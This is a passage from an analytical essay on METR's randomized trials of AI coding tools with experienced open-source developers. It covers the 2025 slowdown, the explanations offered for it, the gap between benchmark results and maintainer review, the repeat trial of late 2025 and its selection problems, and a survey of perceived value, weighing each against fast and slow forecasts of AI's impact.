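S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

An S of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means that they take twice as long. The simplest estimate, the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, gives a slowdown of 34%. But random assignment happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others.

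To correct for this, the researchers used a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The term with δ accounts for the difficulty of the task, so β compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so a rise from 30 to 36 minutes counts the same as one from 100 to 120. The reported slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Since e^0.174 is about 1.19, S is 19%, and a task that takes 120 minutes without AI takes about 143 minutes with it.

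METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, or 122 to 167 minutes for the same task. The lower end is close to zero, and with only 16 people the method of calculation matters. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the result from METR's public data and then applied a method designed for small groups, which leaves out one developer at a time. This gave an interval of −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. Becker and colleagues had already tried several other methods. Most gave similar intervals, and one gave a somewhat wider interval.

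Lijo also found that the figure depends on the type of average used. A regression on logarithms estimates the typical proportional change, but a manager may care about total hours, for which a direct estimate of the change is 24%. The estimates differ because times varied more with AI than without, and the longest tasks weigh heavily in a total. Neither figure measures how often AI helped. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, and Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

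### Expected, felt and measured speed

While the trial was running, METR described it in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. It also had forecasts from the developers, and after the study it asked the developers how much AI had changed their times. The right-hand column applies each forecast or estimate to a task that takes two hours without AI.

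| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and their estimate afterwards by 39. The gap between forecast and result is much better established than the slowdown itself. On the logarithmic scale, the measured effect is a little over two standard errors above zero but more than five above the developers' forecast. AI may not have slowed these developers down, but it almost certainly didn't save them a quarter of their time on these tasks.

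Tasks that the developers expected to be long usually were, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help. They apparently had some idea which tasks suited AI, but greatly overestimated its overall benefit.

The developers used AI for weeks without noticing that it was slowing them down. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare a remembered task with an imagined one. The exit survey also asked for a single figure covering all of a person's tasks. An error of a few minutes per task would be hard to notice, although that alone doesn't explain why the estimates erred so strongly in AI's favour.

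Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial with a simpler, well-defined coding task, in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% but gained more. So subtracting 39 points from every answer would not correct a survey.

Two reviews suggest that METR's participants were not unusual. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that studies of coding assistants report the most favourable results when they rely on developers' perceptions, and more neutral and negative results when they use objective measures. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), self-reported gains and vendors' figures are the highest and independent measurements the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Part of that spread must come from differences in the tools and tasks studied. METR's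 trial is more informative about the gap between perceived and measured effects because it timed developers and asked the same people for their own estimates.

This affects how much a reported speedup should count in the larger argument. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of reporting a large gain if AI saves them time, and a 50% chance if it slows them down. The likelihood ratio of such a report is 1.2, so it is very weak evidence that AI saves time. A thousand similar reports would add little if the developers all misjudge their speed for the same reason.

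### Where the time went

METR analysed 74 of the screen recordings, or 84 hours of work, labelling what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle somewhat more often. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* adds that they spent less time on testing too, and concludes that the extra work with the AI took up all the time saved.

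Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of developers' time, and waiting took about 4%. If those shares held for the two-hour example, they would come to about 19 of the 143 minutes. The task takes 23 minutes longer with AI, even though developers saved some time on coding, so other activities such as prompting must have added time too. These shares are rough because METR labelled the shorter recordings first.

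Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. Three quarters of the developers reported reading every line of the AI's code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, told Fortune that most participants spent a lot of time cleaning up even generally useful output to fit the project.

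When few attempts succeed, the time spent on failed ones can outweigh the time the tool saves. If each attempt takes c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and a share p of attempts succeeds, a successful attempt must save more than c ÷ p minutes, after any cleanup, for the tool to save time overall. With p at 44% and c at 5 minutes, an invented figure, the saving must exceed 11 minutes. An expert who could write the code in ten minutes would therefore lose time on average by asking the AI. The tool would be more useful to someone who needed an hour to write the same code.

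Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed.

### How far the result reaches

Becker and colleagues list six claims for which their trial provides no evidence:

- AI fails to speed up many or most software developers.
- AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will still fail to speed up developers in this same setting in the near future.
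- Nobody could use the existing tools well enough to gain time in this setting.
- Developers with much more experience of AI tools would gain nothing.
- AI did not help these developers on any of their tasks.

The third item matters most to the fast-transformation view. Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and the researchers already had signs that AI could do more of it alone. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A supporter of the fast view can argue that a better model would soon fix these problems. On the slow-diffusion view, benchmarks leave out a large part of the job, including these requirements, so a model that passes more benchmarks might still miss them.

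The result was somewhat more likely under the slow view, in which unreliable models delay useful products. But *AI 2027* also predicted that agents would often fail in mid-2025, and neither camp had predicted that AI would make experts slower. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.5 in favour of the slow view seems fair, and that is too small to count as evidence.

The trial counts more heavily against the narrower claim that the coding tools of early 2025 had already made expert programmers much faster on mature software. *AI 2027* doesn't depend on that claim, but in its scenario AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026. For METR's developers, that would have required the tools to go from slowing them down to saving them a lot of time within about a year. A smaller improvement might be enough for programmers at an AI company, because Becker and colleagues think AI could still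 save a lot of time on small, new projects, and some experimental code fits that description. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools.

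## Competing explanations of the 2025 slowdown

In METR's trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The implications for the two views depend on the cause of the slowdown. It could have disappeared within months if the developers only lacked practice with the tools, but it could last much longer if the AI lacked knowledge that people gain by working on a project for years.

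Becker and colleagues listed 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown and looked for evidence on each in surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. Some factors directly add time to work done with AI, some make the developers unusually strong, some make the AI unusually weak, and the rest are distortions caused by the experiment.

| Category | Evidence for | Unclear | Evidence against |
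|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs time directly | Over-optimism about AI | Choosing ease over speed; poor first versions that need repair after review | |
| Strong developers | Familiarity with the project | | |
| Weak AI | Large, complex projects; unreliable output; missing unwritten knowledge | Below-average skill with the tools; waiting for output; failure to get the best out of the models | Outdated models |
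| Distortions from the experiment | | Using AI more than usual; unrepresentative tasks; doing more than the task required; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part | An unfamiliar editor; cheating, or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the choice of statistical method |

Missing unwritten knowledge also belongs with the developers' strengths, since they have the knowledge that the AI lacks.

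METR found no supporting evidence for any of the ten experimental distortions, although it could not settle five of them. The evidence for the other factors is modest. Dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each. Even if none of the 21 factors mattered, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would pick out about one by chance. Becker and colleagues call their analysis speculative.

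### The five factors with supporting evidence

Over-optimism explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. They believed, before and after the trial, that AI saved them time. They were free to ignore it on any task, so if they had noticed the slowdown, they could have stopped using it, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero. Over-optimism doesn't explain why AI slowed them down. It also favours neither the fast-transformation view nor the slow-diffusion view, because people could make the same mistake under either.

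Familiarity has the most direct support, because METR could compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks within the trial. In the second half of the study, before each task was randomly assigned, developers rated how much experience they had with that kind of work and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks they expected to do from memory. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another thought an agent had no chance of doing better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code. This matches earlier trials in which AI narrowed the gap between less and more skilled workers, a pattern both views can explain.

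The evidence for size and complexity as an explanation comes mainly from developers' comments and comparisons with other studies. One developer spent time finding and removing odd changes the AI had made elsewhere in the code. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task was small, but it was also new to the developers and probably resembled code the model had seen in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

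The evidence for unreliable output as an explanation comes from usage records as well as interviews. Developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work without it. Both camps expected agents to be unreliable in 2025. They would disagree about how quickly reliability would improve, which a trial lasting a few months cannot measure.

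The evidence on unwritten knowledge consists of what the developers told METR. One knew that a particular line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, and found it very hard to give the model that kind of information. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the project.

If this factor proved important and lasting, it would support the slow-diffusion view more than any of the other four, because it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about learning by doing. A supporter of the fast-transformation view can reply that open-source projects publish their code, discussions and past changes, so an agent could study ten years of them in an afternoon. The trial doesn't show whether the missing knowledge was in those records or known only to the developers.

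### Practice with Cursor

Another possible explanation is that the developers used the tools badly. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's live training lasted about half an hour. If this was the problem, developers with more practice should have done better.

METR found little sign that inexperience with AI tools explained the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first tasks with AI, up to the first eight, made little difference, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result had been told how many participants had experience with AI tools, and they still predicted a large speedup.

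The paper reported one exception, a developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience who was roughly 25% faster with AI. This supported the idea that developers become faster with AI after long practice. After publication, however, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including both developers changes the estimate for those with more than 50 hours of experience from a 25% speedup to about zero.

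Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do. Becker and colleagues add that long use of AI could weaken a developer's unaided skills, which would make the AI look more helpful without any real gain. If there were a steep learning curve, it would fit both the slow view, in which learning curves help delay early adoption, and the fast view, because staff at AI companies get far more practice than most programmers. The likelihood ratio would therefore be close to 1, meaning the learning curve would barely favor either view.

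### Small numbers, reported hours and chosen tasks

In *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), computer scientist Ben Recht objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial. All 16 people worked both with and without AI, so the study had no separate control group and applied the treatment to tasks rather than people.

Comparing each developer's tasks with and without AI removes lasting differences in skill, which could easily dominate a comparison between two groups of eight. But tasks done by the same person can affect one another. Developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. If they did the tasks without AI first, while fresh, those tasks might have gone faster for that reason alone. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

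The small sample matters most when readers apply the result to other programmers. METR estimates that three quarters of the developers, which would be 12 of the 16, were slower with AI. If each developer had been equally likely to be faster or slower, at least 12 would have been slower about 4% of the time. The individual estimates are too uncertain to show who benefited. The interval for one participant's result ran from taking 40% less time with AI to taking three times as long.

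Developers' self-reported hours are a smaller worry, since screen recordings showed nearly the same slowdown. METR also had to estimate the time spent on repairs after review for 27 tasks that had not gone through code review by the end of the study. It tested extreme assumptions, adding an hour to the missing cases in one condition and nothing in the other, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

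Unfinished tasks could have biased the result if developers had abandoned hard tasks more often when they couldn't use AI. They failed to complete seven tasks where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work proved too hard, but told METR that whether AI was allowed had not influenced their decisions.

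Unfamiliarity with the editor doesn't explain the slowdown either, since the slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors with and without AI. The models were also current for most of the work, which took place before their successors came out.

METR had less control over which tasks developers submitted. Participants described their tasks as normal work but fairly small. One said he had held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk doing them without AI. If AI helps most with such tasks, the trial underestimated its value. But small, clearly defined tasks should also suit AI, and they may suit experts even more, so Becker and colleagues could not tell which way the bias runs.

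### What participants remembered

Participants' accounts suggest how a tool could slow developers down without anyone noticing. The sole active maintainer of a project with more than a million lines of code did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. He was surprised by how badly the agent matched the project's style, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. He refined his instructions until it wrote three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong again and he had to restart it. He found it more fun to make a game of getting the agent to do all the repetitive work than to type the code himself, but he didn't think it was faster.

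Another participant compared the AI to a button that might solve a hard problem at once. Finding a difficult bug is satisfying, so a developer may keep trying the AI even when it rarely works. A third said that in his ordinary work he tended to look at social media while the AI ran and stay there long after it finished, though he was more careful during the trial.

These accounts fit the recordings, in which developers were idle somewhat more often when they could use AI. But all the participants knew about the slowdown before they published their accounts, and people can easily find reasons for a result they already know. The participants had also badly misjudged their own speed in earlier estimates. Their accounts can suggest what to measure, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused the slowdown.

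Enjoyment may also explain why 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor after the trial. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, while others noticed no difference. A programmer might reasonably accept that a task takes longer if it is less tiring. In that case people would adopt AI quickly without becoming more productive, so fast adoption alone would be weak evidence for the fast-transformation view.

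The maintainer of the large project thought the most promising approach was to run many agents at once and review one agent's work while the others continued. He had worked on one task at a time, so his results don't show whether this would be faster. If it worked, the time an agent spends stuck would matter much less, although a person would still have to check its code.

### Passing the tests and joining the project

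The result was surprising partly because the same generation of models did well on benchmarks. When METR published the trial, it offered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with those scores. The trial might underestimate what AI can do because of an undetected flaw or an unusual setting. Benchmarks and users' enthusiastic reports might overestimate what AI can do. Or the trial, the benchmarks and the reports might all be roughly right, but about different kinds of work.

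Benchmarks usually grade code by running automated tests, which miss some of what maintainers of mature projects require. To measure how much this matters, METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The agent's code passed all the tests written by the project's developers 38% of the time. METR staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and none was ready to be merged into the project. Even the four attempts that had passed every test lacked adequate tests of their own.

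These tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. In METR's earlier benchmark work, the same model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. The two success rates are similar, so the trial's tasks were apparently not much harder than benchmark tasks when a computer did the grading. The difference appeared when people judged whether the code was usable.

Staff estimated that repairing an attempt would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Both figures are well below 1.3 hours. If these estimates are right, a developer should still save time by starting from the agent's code, so poor quality alone doesn't produce a slowdown. Either the estimates are too low, or people lose further time on prompting, waiting and abandoned attempts. The estimates could be too low because METR calls them very rough and the projects' developers didn't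 make them.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

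The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. Across the models, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automated tests' scores. Some of the rejected code failed to solve the problem or broke something else, while some of it worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

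METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI, but the agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard. It concludes that the gap makes the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising. The study is not fully independent of the trial, since Joel Becker and Nate Rush led the trial and are among the four researchers named in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

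Training may contribute to the gap. METR (2026) points out that AI companies can train models on any task that a computer can grade, which makes it hard to design such a task without overestimating performance on real work. The gap also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, Becker distinguished an expert who sees a task for the first time from someone who already knows the work well. An AI that performs as well as the newcomer may still be of little help to the person with that experience.

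Direct evidence therefore supports the explanations based on benchmarks and on different kinds of work. METR's checks make a simple measurement error less likely, but they cannot rule out every flaw in the trial.

### How the camps can read the trial

The slow-diffusion camp sees the result as an example of the gap between what a model can do and how useful it is. On this reading, the developers had a capable model in a product that still required them to check, correct and often discard its output. High scores on SWE-bench Verified would not have shown how much checking and correcting was left to developers.

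In the fast-transformation view, the trial tested tools that companies would soon replace. Becker and colleagues, who do not write for either camp, allow for this reading when they say that with continued progress "we may soon see significant speedup in this setting". One participant found the slowdown plausible for early 2025 but much harder to believe by July, because newer models needed far less guidance. His impression is weak evidence, because the participants had badly misjudged their own speed.

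Neither camp appears to have changed its forecast in a way that can be traced specifically to the trial. By November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had pushed back their dates for strong AGI, but the reasons they gave don't show how much of the change, if any, came from the trial. At least Lifland knew the study well, since Becker and colleagues thank him for comments on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had no dated forecast to revise.

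METR's comparison of automated tests with human review may matter more to forecasts than the 19% figure. One reader discussing *METR Research Update* on the forum LessWrong saw potentially large implications for METR's work on how long a task AI can complete, because many arguments about timelines rely on that work. If automated grading exaggerates AI's ability by a constant factor, the rate of progress is unchanged and a forecast based on it becomes only somewhat later. If the exaggeration grows as scores rise, the forecast could be wrong by much more.

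The maintainers' reviews are only weak evidence about which is happening. Their scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated ones, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on one of the three projects it reversed. The data are therefore compatible with a gap that is growing, steady or shrinking.

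The gap is perhaps two or three times as likely to stay this large through several more generations of models under the slow view as under the fast one. If it closed within a year or two, that would favor the fast view, but less strongly, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept better code and still expect slow adoption. The newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study has no data on whether the gap later closed.

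## The repeat trial of late 2025 and the developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, a month after publishing the 19% slowdown, METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools did better. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February and warned that they were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains.

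### Fifty-seven developers at $50 an hour

Ten of the first trial's 16 developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 new ones. The group had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, over three times as many tasks as in the first trial. Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

METR again let developers list their own tasks and randomly chose which ones allowed AI, but it cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. During 2025, more open-source developers had also begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task while the developer does something else.

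| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 143 minutes |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 98 minutes |
| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 115 minutes |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

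The change since the first trial is better supported. If these are all 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the returning developers' result is about 2.3 standard errors from the first trial's, which would be unusual by chance. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect, however, because six of the original developers were missing and the pay, tools and tasks had all changed. The two groups in the second trial differ by only about one standard error, so the returning developers may not really have gained more than the new recruits.

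Some people posted online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this claim. The 18% comes from ten people, the interval around it includes zero, and METR had said that the data were unreliable. The figure is also a reduction in time per task, which would mean 22% more tasks an hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration" from recent models, but METR's full post is more cautious. There, METR thought AI was likely helping developers more than in early 2025, but based this on conversations with participants and called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

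### The tasks that developers kept back

A larger share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though they would be paid and could choose the tasks. The trial therefore lacks the developers who expected most from AI. One participant in the first trial, invited back for the second, was torn between providing new data and using AI.

The developers who did join could still decide which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This is the share of developers who held back at least one task, so the share of missing tasks may be much smaller. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were affected, which limits the bias.

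Random assignment can't correct for this, because it covers only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and that AI helps enormously with four of them:

| Tasks | Number | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Other tasks | 6 | 100 | 95 |

The ten tasks take 1,000 minutes without AI and 650 with it, so the true saving is 35%. If she withholds the four that suit AI, the trial measures only the 5% saving on the other six. If she withholds two of the four, it measures 24%. But a trial would also measure 5% if she submitted everything and AI saved 5% on every task, so the times on submitted tasks can't show which happened.

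METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial partly supports this assumption, since AI did not slow developers on the tasks where they expected it to help most. It also showed that they greatly overestimate the gain, so their reasons for holding tasks back are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

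Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short, so the benefit of AI looks too small. Some also reported that the quality of their code or the amount of testing and documentation depended on whether they had AI. That could bias the comparison either way, since a task takes longer with extra tests and less time if the code is careless.

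### Several agents at once

Developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some told METR that this made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Suppose a developer starts three agents on separate tasks, each task takes an hour from start to finish, and all three are done within 80 minutes. If she records an hour for each, the total is 180 minutes, more than twice the time she spent.

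METR researcher Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and Deng divided this by the time the staff had spent (METR, 2026). The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng thinks trials that assign tasks one at a time may underestimate what AI can do for people who run several agents at once.

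The transcripts have the opposite selection problem from the trial. They contain only work for which people chose to use an agent, so Deng treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on the true gain. In a check on 34 cases, the AI model's estimates were also usually higher than people's. The trial probably underestimates the gain and the transcripts probably overestimate it, which leaves a very wide range between them, even before allowing for the differences between METR's staff and open-source developers.

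### A reanalysis of who gained and on what

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the trial data METR had published to examine whether AI's effect varied between tasks and between developers. If AI helped much more with some submitted tasks than with others, it would be more plausible that it would have greatly sped up the missing tasks. TFD first estimated that AI reduced task times by 6% across the whole sample.

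TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour. The estimated reduction was 12% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. One would expect this difference if developers can recognize work that suits AI, but TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because larger thresholds gave larger differences. The threshold also favours long tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute job.

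TFD gives no confidence intervals. METR's intervals for the two groups imply a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the overall estimate, and the standard error for a difference between two subsets would be at least twice that. A gap of 7 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. The largest individual reduction was 25%. With 57 developers, the largest estimate is usually partly luck, although the pull towards the average reduces this problem.

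TFD also tried a rough adjustment for selection. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks were better suited to AI, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. This gave a 20% reduction in time. TFD used assumptions meant to favour a large speedup and did not present 20% as a best guess. But the true figure could be higher, because developers may have held back tasks on which AI saves far more time than on any they submitted. For example, cutting a task from 20 hours to two would be a 90% reduction.

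### What a refusal is evidence of

A developer who refuses to work without AI clearly prefers having it but, like the developers in the first trial, may be wrong about how much time it saves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which most participants preferred Copilot even though it did not help them finish sooner or succeed more often. Working by hand can also start to feel intolerable once people are used to something easier. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

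Refusing is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the developer gives up pay. METR paid $50 an hour, so a 20-hour task done without AI would have earned the developer $1,000. Turning it down suggests that the developer valued those hours at more than $50 each, which is plausible for an experienced programmer whatever the benefit of AI. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, the same task would have earned $3,000, and the developer might have accepted. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks refusals increased more because of higher expectations of AI than because of lower pay. Both changed at once, so the trial's data can't separate their effects.

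Some of the expected savings are also too large for the forecasting error in the first trial to explain. Developers in that trial took a little over one and a half times as long with AI as they had forecast. If the developer who expected to finish a 20-hour task in two hours was off by the same factor, the task would take about three hours, still 85% less than 20. This assumes that 20 hours was a fair estimate of the time without AI, and the example comes from one developer's most extreme tasks.

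METR later tried to measure this preference with a May 2026 survey that asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up their AI tools (METR, 2026). The answers are hypothetical, and a high price could reflect how comfortable the tools make work as well as how much faster they make it.

### METR's results since February 2026

The trial has had no direct successor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling on this subject. METR's *Notes* up to mid-November include no new trial comparing developers with and without AI. Its November study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on company records and interviews.

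The closest thing to a new trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked all participants to speed up the same fine-tuning script and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

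This design avoids the problem of refusals, since everyone has AI and nobody can withhold the task. But with no unaided group, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also covers only one task, whose result a computer can easily measure, and both camps expect fast progress on tasks of that kind.

### How each view can use the second trial

On the fast-transformation view, the second trial shows tools improving quickly. Within about a year, the estimate for experienced developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup, and the trial was missing some of the people and tasks likely to gain most. *AI 2027* describes algorithmic progress running 50% faster in early 2026, which would mean making the same progress in a third less time. A reduction that large is within the interval for returning developers but well outside the one for new recruits, which extends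 only to a 15% reduction. A supporter can fairly reply that staff at an AI company do different work, and that the new recruits' interval doesn't cover the tasks they withheld from the trial.

Supporters of the slow-diffusion view can accept that the tools have improved as much as they have. Open-source developers choose their own tasks and can change how they work without permission, so they should be among the first to benefit. *METR's developer productivity research* similarly calls such trials a narrow window on software delivery, because they leave out teams and their organizations. On this view, developers' refusals to work without AI show rapid early adoption by keen individuals, while the changes that take decades happen in companies and industries.

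Both camps expected coding agents to improve during 2025. If a shift of this size had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 50% chance under the slow one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, too close to 1 to count as evidence. The missing data bring the ratio even closer to 1, because a trial missing the tasks best suited to AI could show a small speedup whether the true gain was modest or very large. The second trial does weaken one argument for the slow view, since the 2025 slowdown no longer looks like a lasting effect of AI coding tools.

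## Hours saved and value produced

METR's two trials measured how long tasks took, but a worker who finishes sooner has not necessarily produced anything more valuable. When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. The gap matters because people on both sides of the debate often cite time savings as if they were gains in output.

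### The survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran the survey from February to April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

Respondents answered one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For the first value question, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. For the third, they gave a fraction of the value, which should be one half for someone who answered "two months" to the first.

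METR also asked one of these questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in its first trial believed they had made, although AI had slowed them down. The survey respondents were different people answering a question about value, but they may well have overestimated their 2025 gain in a similar way.

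METR used a convenience sample of people it could easily reach, drawn from GitHub, X, university and conference directories, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong or unusual opinions about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each.

To find careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for contradictions, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. About a third of respondents had no contradictions, and the most common problem was a working week whose parts added up to far more than 100%. The answers about value agreed only moderately, and those given in months differed noticeably from those given as a fraction, though the two should have matched. METR had also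 expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this.

Such checks can detect inconsistent answers, but not a mistake that affects all of a person's answers in the same way. For example, a programmer who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of her work can report this consistently in three different ways.

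METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial, so they may have adjusted their answers to be more accurate, or adjusted them too far. They may also do different work, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff answered more accurately, which would mean that most other respondents exaggerated.

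METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In two cases it could see some of the work and was confident the person had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions went beyond what it thought agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR still considers the medians plausible, although it suspects people would give lower answers if they thought for longer.

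The survey's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary rather than go without AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and some respondents named amounts above their entire estimated pay. The amount an employee would give up also leaves out most of what the tools are worth to the employer.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

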